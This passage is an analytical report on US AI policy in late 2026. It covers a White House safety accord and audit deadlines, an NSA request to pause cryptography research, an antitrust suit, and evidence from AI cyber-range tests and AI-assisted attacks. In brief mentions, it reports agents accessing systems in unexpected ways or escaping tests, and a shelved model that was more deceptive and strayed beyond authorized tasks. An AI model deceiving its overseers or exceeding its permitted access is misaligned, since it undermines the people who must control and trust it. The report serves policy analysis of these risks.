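They also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on AI risk in three areas: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and the control of AI models. Emil Michael, a Pentagon undersecretary and another vice chair, took on the job of building a system for companies to report breaches, hacks and *jailbreaks* (tricks for getting around a model's safeguards) to the government. According to a White House account that Stan cites, attendees did not discuss any new laws or rules at the meeting.

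A month after Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a smart president, his officials were demanding incident reports from companies. This does increase oversight if companies comply, but they usually file a report after something has gone wrong, and they can keep developing the model while officials read it.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. By China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control." Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement after the talks included that promise, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*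 (2026).

"Joint guardrails" is warmer language than Trump used in September, when he said he would rather not "integrate" with China on AI. But the term could cover very different rules. A joint ceiling on computing power would limit how fast companies could train models, while a rule that a person must approve every missile launch would not. The governments have not said which kind they mean, so for now they have promised only more talks.

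### The December deadlines

The accord set no deadlines, but the task force and the companies agreed on some when they met on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists five commitments from the White House statement. By 31 December each company was to form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models, hire an outside auditor, and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it was to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it would "aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review whether it was keeping the accord.

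Under the controls, companies are supposed to make sure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways," according to a Reuters report that The Jerusalem Post published as *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. OpenAI's agents had accessed Hugging Face's systems in such a way in July. Trump had called the warnings about AI a hoax in September, but in December his officials were getting companies to guard against one of the things people had warned about.

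The deadlines are still easy to meet. A company has to hire an auditor by the end of December, but Stan points out that the auditor has no deadline for finishing. Because each company hires its own auditor, auditors may worry that being too strict will lose them the client. The standards are also "internal," which seems to let each company set its own minimum.

More importantly, neither report mentions any duty to hold back a model that fails. Suppose an auditor finds that a new model lies about what it has done. The company could fix the model, delay it or release it anyway. Auditing would slow development if the company had to fix or delay the model.

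### The request about cryptography

The New York Times reported on the same day, 3 December, that the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and helps protect American ones, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. The agency also wanted them to limit any further work to a small team coordinating closely with it. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, says the Times relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter, and that the request was already weeks old.

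Encryption keeps messages private by relying on mathematical problems that computers cannot solve in a reasonable time. RSA, a common method, relies on the difficulty of splitting a very large number into its prime factors. If AI finds a fast way to solve such a problem, software makers cannot simply patch the flaw, and everyone who uses the method has to replace it. On 2 December the NSA had urged organizations to move quickly to *post-quantum cryptography*, a newer family of methods meant to resist quantum computers.

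VandeHei (2026) gave a fuller account in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, published by Axios. He writes that OpenAI, Anthropic and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the government they were progressing much faster than they had expected on the mathematics behind encryption. They had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. He reports that the administration asked them to pause, partly because intelligence officials feared that China could steal the work. It was unclear whether all of the companies paused.

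OpenAI may already have stopped using its AI on mathematical problems whose solutions could break cryptography. Faisal cites a report in The Information that the company's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff in mid-November not to do this work. He reportedly warned that a breakthrough could "melt the internet." Neither account makes clear whether the NSA's request led to this instruction.

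On 5 December the two companies confirmed part of the story in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026). While testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and had reported them to the government. They wrote that the weaknesses were not "an immediate threat to the public" and did not affect the government's post-quantum standards. They had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models, and they were adding safeguards to stop models from helping to develop new attacks.

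The companies defended the research without announcing a pause or mentioning that anyone had asked for one. They said that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act, and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not keep adversaries from making the same discoveries. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, interprets this as pushback against people who want to restrict American companies' work on cryptography.

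By December, the administration and Anthropic had almost switched positions. The administration, which had refused a slowdown because China would gain from it, was reportedly asking for one. Anthropic had earlier asked for a slowdown but was now pointing out that "American labs are not the only research labs."

Both positions are more consistent than they look. If Chinese spies can steal an American discovery, making it sooner could help China, so someone who cares mainly about beating China can still want a pause. Amodei wanted time to study dangerous models, and testing what they can do to encryption is one way to study them.

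Such a pause would also do little to slow AI in general. The companies could keep training models and making them better at mathematics. The models might gain the ability to break encryption anyway, and a company that had stopped testing for that ability would be less likely to notice.

On 8 December the NSA disputed reports that it had asked for a pause and said it wasn't slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). The agency could have asked for a narrow pause without considering that slowing AI, so the denial may partly be about wording. Two news organizations reported a request, but both relied on unnamed sources, possibly the same ones. The NSA probably made some request, but it is unknown how firm it was or whether Anthropic complied.

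### What happened to the slowdown proposal

Within a week of the executives' proposal, on 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026).

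American antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrain trade. A customer might object to a slowdown as he would to carmakers agreeing not to improve their engines, since he would keep paying for a product that improved more slowly. The subscribers still have to show that the companies made an agreement, and several executives publicly endorsing the same essay is weak evidence of one.

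Amodei had foreseen the antitrust problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver covering safety talks, while Altman said safety work need not wait for one. Both could be right, because the legal risk depends on the kind of work. Rivals probably face little risk in warning each other that models have learned to cheat on a certain test. An agreement to release models less often, or to cap their rate of improvement, looks far more like the conduct that antitrust law forbids. A waiver therefore matters most for the part of Amodei's plan that would slow AI development.

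The accord and the December deadlines, as Basu and Stan describe them, do not include an antitrust waiver. In November the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about such a waiver in *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. The administration could have turned to Ferguson's commission, which enforces antitrust law, to write that guidance.

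One company, OpenAI, held back a model on its own. It had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but shelved it, Reuters reported on 28 September in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. According to the Wall Street Journal, it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorized tasks.

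This is a point in favor of Sacks. The decision may also have cost OpenAI some sales. But the delay was short, since OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published that month, OpenAI said its stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

A company can slow its releases without slowing development, because its researchers can use a model to build the next one before the public gets it. The public is safer from misuse in the meantime, but Amodei's main worry was AI speeding up the development of more AI, which can happen entirely inside a company.

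There is no sign of a coordinated slowdown. No company in these reports accepted a shared limit on how quickly it would improve its models or agreed with its rivals to delay one. VandeHei describes progress as faster than the companies expected. On the day of the accord, OpenAI presented many new products at its developer conference and was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from investors, though Altman also said the company would postpone selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions." Amodei was still asking for a speed limit in his second essay, published on 30 November.

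That doesn't necessarily end the lawsuit, because competitors can break the law by making an agreement they never carry out. But it makes it harder for the subscribers to show that a slowdown cost them anything.

### Whether the administration changed its mind

| Date (2026) | Act | Effect on development |
|---|---|---|
| 25–26 September | The United States and China announce an AI dialogue and incident channel | Promises talks |
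| 29 September | Six companies sign the White House accord | Adds voluntary oversight |
| 15 October | The task force adopts its charter and begins work on incident reporting | Adds oversight |
| November | Trump and Xi discuss "joint guardrails" | Promises talks |
| Before 3 December | The NSA reportedly asks for a pause in cryptography research | Would limit one line of research; the NSA disputes the reports |
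| 3 December | The task force and the companies set deadlines | Adds dates to the voluntary oversight |

In September Trump refused to slow AI down and dismissed the need for new safeguards. By December he still refused to slow it down, but his administration's approach to safeguards had changed a good deal, from a president's good judgment to auditors, board reviews and a system for reporting incidents.

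The shift looks smaller compared with what the administration was doing before September. Trump's June order on cyber testing had already set up a voluntary review of new models, though it gave officials no authority to approve or block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026). The accord covers more than cyber risks and includes outside auditors, but it is also voluntary.

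VandeHei writes that the NSA occasionally slows unreleased models, and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models," in something like "a secret regulatory regime." If he is right, officials were limiting some models while the president promised not to stifle growth. VandeHei does not name the models or say when this happened, and he may be counting the June ban on two Anthropic models. Officials could also stop particular models that seem dangerous and still want the industry as a whole to go as fast as it can.

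The administration's reasons stayed much the same. On 5 December Clayton reminded the companies of their promises under the accord, then described the government's aim as "ensuring America's leadership" in these technologies, guided by safety, security and prosperity. His statement, quoted in *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), is a more careful version of the position Trump took in September. The task force still had more than two months of its 120 days left, so its members could recommend something stricter.

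### No mention of the Pentagon warning

None of the reports on these acts connects them with Stanton's warning. Trump's officials and the companies were responding to agents that had escaped from tests, to competition with China and, in December, to weaknesses in encryption. The task force came closest to Stanton's subject when it asked for a report on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, and it assigned a Pentagon official to build the reporting system. But that system is meant to collect warnings from AI companies and would not show how many military computers lack patches.

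The NSA's advice on encryption is more relevant to Stanton's complaint, although a different discovery prompted it. To follow it, an organization has to find every system that uses the old methods and replace those methods without cutting anyone off. OpenAI and Anthropic expect to finish their changeovers in the first half of 2027. The Pentagon will probably need longer because it has many old systems and incomplete records.

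## What later attacks and tests say about slowing down or speeding up

In September, people arguing about Stanton's networks and the pace of AI had to rely mostly on forecasts. By early December, British and American security agencies had reported attacks by people using AI agents, and a British government institute had tested OpenAI's newest models in attacks on a well-defended practice network. This evidence strongly supports Stanton's case for maintenance. It is less clear on whether slowing AI down would help defenders, because defenders use AI too and attackers can keep using existing models.

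### The test on a hardened network

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests models on *cyber ranges*, simulated networks for practicing attacks. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an AISI range that imitated a small, weakly defended company. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that two OpenAI models had completed a much harder one.

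The institute took five months to design, build and secure the new range, Zero Energy, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). AISI had deliberately left a way into its earlier ranges, but not into Zero Energy. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British agency that advises on cyber defense, reviewed the design.

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes a range that imitated a company doing sensitive commercial research, with separate Windows systems for its corporate, management and research work. Administrators had a dedicated workstation, and software on the machines monitored for attacks. Each model started on a computer that could reach the network but had no login for it. It had to recover the *hash*, or scrambled form, of the chief administrator's password for the research systems,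 which would give it control of them. Nobody told the models how to do this or helped them.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | No figure | No figure |

The five hours in Constantin's headline refers to GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which cost about $50. Its median run took about three times as long but was still cheap compared with hiring people to attack a network. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do on its earlier ranges. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." AISI said the results supported OpenAI's "Critical" rating of both models' cyber abilities.

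Some of the test's conditions made it easier than a real attack. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), AISI's technical report, stresses that the institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, which a member of the public would have to get past. OpenAI says that in its own tests of attempts to get around the safeguards, Astra refuses 91.5 percent of forbidden requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one request in 12 still succeeds, but a 15-hour attack needs many requests, and OpenAI monitors accounts it considers risky.

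A mistake in the range's router also let the models disguise their connections as coming from inside the network, so they could skip the outer machines that AISI had meant them to break into first. AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects login secrets, because it did not work well on simulated machines.

More importantly, the network's protective software ran automatically, but no person or AI system responded to what it found. *Water sector passes, government sector fails* (Starks, 2026) shows how much a response can matter. In an exercise described in August, testers from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) broke into both organizations they tested. The water facility quickly isolated them, while the government organization failed to act on its security alerts. An AI agent that needs 15 hours gives defenders plenty of time to respond if they act on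 their alerts.

In other respects, Zero Energy was probably harder to attack than many parts of the Pentagon's network, because it had no software left over from earlier decades and no real users to trick. Its patches dated from before September 2026, so they were at least two months old when AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. The old patches make the test less representative of a perfectly maintained network but more relevant to Stanton's networks, where operators had postponed upkeep for much longer.

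These models still cannot break into everything. The AI security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on real software and hardware. Its paper *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a success rate of 39 percent on the "Hard" challenges, compared with 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any of the "Elite" challenges. GPT-6 Astra's success rate was lower on the "Medium" challenges, at 30 percent, so the labels are only a rough guide to difficulty. Tests by both companies and governments show a large improvement between the two models, within a single generation.

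The NCSC responded the same day with a post titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* summarizes its advice as exposing less to the internet and installing patches within hours. An organization that has put off maintenance for three decades is far from able to do that.

### The autumn attacks

Criminals and spies were already using AI agents on real targets, though with simpler methods. On 24 November the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers were using *agentic offensive frameworks*, programs that direct an AI model through the steps of a break-in. Developers had built these frameworks so that organizations could test their own defenses, but attackers combined them with cheap open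 models or bought illegal access to closed ones.

The NCSC wrote that these attackers had exploited no new weaknesses, and that good security practice could prevent "nearly everything" it had seen. The agents were faster, cheaper and more persistent than human attackers, and could find a forgotten password or an unprotected connection in minutes. Stanton had made a similar point about small flaws that people once had little reason to worry about. *Cyber chief*, an NCSC news release, blamed "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organizations exposed.

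The most widely reported framework was ARTEX. JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026) reprints a November alert in which the FBI wrote that attackers had been using ARTEX since at least August against many sectors, including defense and government. In some cases they gained privileged access less than three hours after choosing a target. One campaign stole personal information about some 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. Another compromised customers of a cloud backup service and led to attempted logins at more than 2,250 other organizations.

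On 5 December the FBI widened its warning to other frameworks. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026) describes campaigns since at least October against several critical infrastructure sectors, including government and law enforcement. Skinner (2026) notes in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* that the bureau did not identify the attackers or the agencies they had targeted. CISA said that week that it had responded to "numerous" such attacks, including some on federal civilian agencies.

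None of these accounts reports that an AI agent broke into a Pentagon network. "Defense" in the November alert could mean contractors. Skinner also mentions recent outages at several federal agencies, including the NSA, but officials attributed most of them to technical faults.

It is hard to tell how large the rise was. Martin's article gives no figures for it, and ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) notes that the FBI did not count incidents either. Some of the increase may come from defenders learning what to look for. The current frameworks are easy to detect, and ARTEX sometimes puts its own name in the traffic it sends, though attackers who remove the name are harder to count.

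The NCSC's reassuring estimate has the same problem. Agents that try thousands of known weaknesses are easier to notice than someone quietly using a zero-day, so the attacks the agency has seen may be unusually preventable. Still, the estimate is good evidence that ordinary maintenance would stop a great many attacks. According to ThreatRoundup, people still choose the targets and supervise the agents. These campaigns were ordinary crime and spying done faster, and they give little evidence about whether AI agents will attack on their own initiative.

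### Why the number of flaws doubled rather than rising tenfold

By mid-November, organizations that track software flaws had recorded more than 100,000 new vulnerabilities in 2026, over twice the total for all of 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributed most of the increase to AI. Attackers had exploited about 1.4 percent of the new vulnerabilities, a share that had barely changed, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026).

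The share of flaws that attackers use has held steady, but the number has roughly doubled. At 100,000 flaws, 1.4 percent is 1,400, while the same share of the 2025 total would be fewer than 700. Organizations also can't ignore the other 98.6 percent, because nobody knows in advance which flaws attackers will choose or combine.

*UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that on 3 November, British officials said experts had not yet seen exploitation rise along with the number of flaws. Attackers may need time to use newly recorded flaws. The number of flaws they use can also differ from the number of attacks, because thousands of attackers can use one flaw. The rise the NCSC reported later that month involved familiar weaknesses, some of which, such as forgotten passwords, would never appear on a list of software flaws.

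Stanton's tenfold figure was apparently about zero-days, which are flaws that have no patch yet. The recorded total also includes many flaws that already have one, so the two can grow at different rates. Suppose researchers recorded 50,000 flaws in one year, and attackers were using 100 of them before a patch existed. If the next year's totals were 100,000 and 1,000, the recorded total would have doubled while the number of zero-days used in attacks rose tenfold.

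The difference could also come from undisclosed flaws. A researcher who finds a flaw usually tells the software's maker privately and waits for a patch, since an announcement would help attackers. If AI is finding flaws faster than makers can fix them, many will be missing from the public total. Stanton also gave no starting date, so his increase could cover more than one year. The public total therefore neither confirms nor refutes his figure, and it doesn't show how many of the flaws are on Pentagon computers.

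### Whether faster AI helps defenders

Software contains a large but limited number of flaws. If defenders use AI to find one and the maker fixes it before attackers notice, everyone who installs the patch is safer from then on. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, said in his November speech that AI was "enabling vulnerabilities to be found and fixed faster than ever." The project that maintains Linux, an operating system that runs much of the internet, had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in the previous month.

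AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, which introduces a joint post with the NCSC, lists system hardening and better threat detection among the other ways AI can help. *Hardening* means closing off unnecessary ways into a system, such as an old login page that nobody uses. Slowing AI development could deny defenders better AI for this work. That is a stronger reason for Trump to keep going than the claim that the dangers are a hoax.

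The weak point is fixing flaws, which is much slower than finding them. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of the flaws its AI has found in other people's software. VulnCheck counted 217 flaws in the ledger marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). On those figures, about 4 percent had a recorded fix.

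The true share may be higher, since a maintainer can fix a flaw before anyone updates the ledger. Some reports may also have been too recent for anyone to act on. But the gap is probably too large for these explanations to account for all of it. Many programs depend on a few volunteers, who have to check each report, write a fix and make sure it doesn't break anything else.

The ledger also leaves out the stage Stanton complained about, when organizations have to install the fixes. An office that can test and install 100 patches a month keeps up easily if it receives 80. If AI doubles the number to 160, the office falls behind by 60 a month and has 720 waiting after a year. Even though the patched software is better, the office is running more software with known flaws than before.

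Those flaws are easier to attack than unknown ones, because the patch shows where they are. In an earlier forecast, the NCSC wrote that by 2027 AI would "almost certainly" help attackers exploit known vulnerabilities, increasing attacks on systems without the latest fixes. So finding more flaws can make a badly maintained network less safe, even if defenders find them.

AI could also write and install patches, which is part of what the Army wants from Project Griffin. But defenders have to be more careful with agents than attackers do, because a defender's agent that crashes a server disrupts the network it is supposed to protect, while an attacker whose agent does the same may lose little except a chance to get in. NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* makes the general point that defenders cannot use AI in the same way as attackers. David Chismon, a technology chief at the agency,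 expects AI to help attackers more in the short term because autonomous defenses are not yet mature enough to rely on.

The argument for going faster is therefore strongest for AI that speeds up repairs. A model that only finds flaws faster may help Linux developers who can fix a thousand flaws a month, but it may do little for an organization with years of patches to install.

### Whether slowing down helps defenders

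More than 100 signatories of an open letter warned of a "limited window" to prepare for AI attacks, according to CBS News' *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"*. A slowdown might extend that window by delaying attackers' access to more capable models, which would give organizations longer to catch up on their patches.

Slowing down would not remove the models and tools that attackers already have. For example, ARTEX's developer withdrew it from GitHub, a site for sharing code, on 8 October after reports of its misuse, but people had already copied it. ThreatRoundup cites a count of 8,427 ARTEX control panels visible on the internet between June and late November, of which 7,596 first appeared after the withdrawal. Researchers run some of these panels, so the count does not measure the number of attackers, but it shows that the tool kept spreading.

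ARTEX is a framework rather than a model, but the same applies to an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. Attackers were using cheap open models in the autumn, so a slowdown at Anthropic and OpenAI starting in September would probably have prevented few of those attacks. It would have done more to delay abilities that no attacker had yet.

How long such a delay might last depends partly on how closely open-weight models follow the best closed ones. The research group Epoch AI estimated this gap in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026), published in October. If the gap stays that large, an open-weight model could match GPT-6.2 Astra's performance on Zero Energy by about May or June 2027. It could happen sooner, because the older GPT-6 Astra also beat the range.

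A slowdown that began now might not move that date, because OpenAI has already built the model that others would be trying to match. A slowdown would have more effect on whatever comes after GPT-6.2 Astra.

### A worked example

Suppose a military network needs 12 months of repairs, and a frontier model is about to gain a new hacking ability that its maker keeps attackers from using. An open-weight model gains the same ability 6.5 months later, which is the middle of Epoch AI's range. Attackers can then use it on any part of the network that still needs repair, so the network is exposed for the remaining 5.5 months.

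Suppose the frontier companies slow down for three months before their models reach this ability. If the open-weight developers are also delayed by three months, attackers have to wait 9.5 months and the network is exposed for only 2.5. If the open-weight developers are not delayed, the slowdown changes neither the wait nor the length of the exposure.

If AI instead halves the repair time, the work takes six months and finishes half a month before attackers gain the ability, so there is no exposure. But faster development might also help attackers sooner, and a slowdown might delay the AI that helps with repairs. The table includes both possibilities.

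| Case | Attackers gain the ability | Repairs end | Exposure |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nothing changes | Month 6.5 | Month 12 | 5.5 months |
| Three-month slowdown, and followers slip equally | Month 9.5 | Month 12 | 2.5 months |
| Three-month slowdown, but followers do not slip | Month 6.5 | Month 12 | 5.5 months |
| AI halves the repair time | Month 6.5 | Month 6 | None |
| AI halves the repair time, but attackers gain the ability three months sooner | Month 3.5 | Month 6 | 2.5 months |
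| Slowdown delays the repair AI by three months, and followers slip equally | Month 9.5 | Month 7.5 | None |
| Slowdown delays the repair AI by three months, but followers do not slip | Month 6.5 | Month 7.5 | 1 month |

In the last two rows, engineers do three months of repairs at the old speed. The remaining nine months of work then take 4.5 months with AI, so the engineers finish after 7.5 months.

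Whether a slowdown would also delay open-weight developers depends on how they make progress. Those that copy frontier companies' methods or train on their models' output would have less to copy, while those that rely on their own research could carry on as before. The effect would probably be in between. If open-weight developers were delayed half as long as the frontier companies, the three-month slowdown would reduce the exposure from 5.5 months to 4.

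Faster repair does better than a slowdown in this example partly because of the numbers chosen. Halving the repair time saves six months, while the slowdown lasts three. Nobody has shown that AI can halve the time needed to repair the Pentagon's networks, and much of that work involves replacing old equipment and finding out what depends on it. If the repairs took two years, the network would be exposed for 17.5 months without a slowdown and for 14.5 months with one, even if it delayed every follower by the full three months.

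In the example, the network also stays unsafe until the last repair, though a sensible administrator would fix the most dangerous parts first. Exposure might not lead to a break-in, since defenders may notice the attacker in time. But repair never really ends, because researchers keep finding new flaws in software that was up to date the month before.

It is too optimistic about which attackers have to wait for an open-weight model. The NCSC found that criminals can buy illegal access to closed models, and a spy might steal one. A hostile state could also build its own model and keep it secret, which is where Trump's argument about racing China is strongest. If a state already had the new ability, the network would be exposed for the full 12 months, however much American companies slowed down. AI that halved the repair time would cut the exposure to six months.
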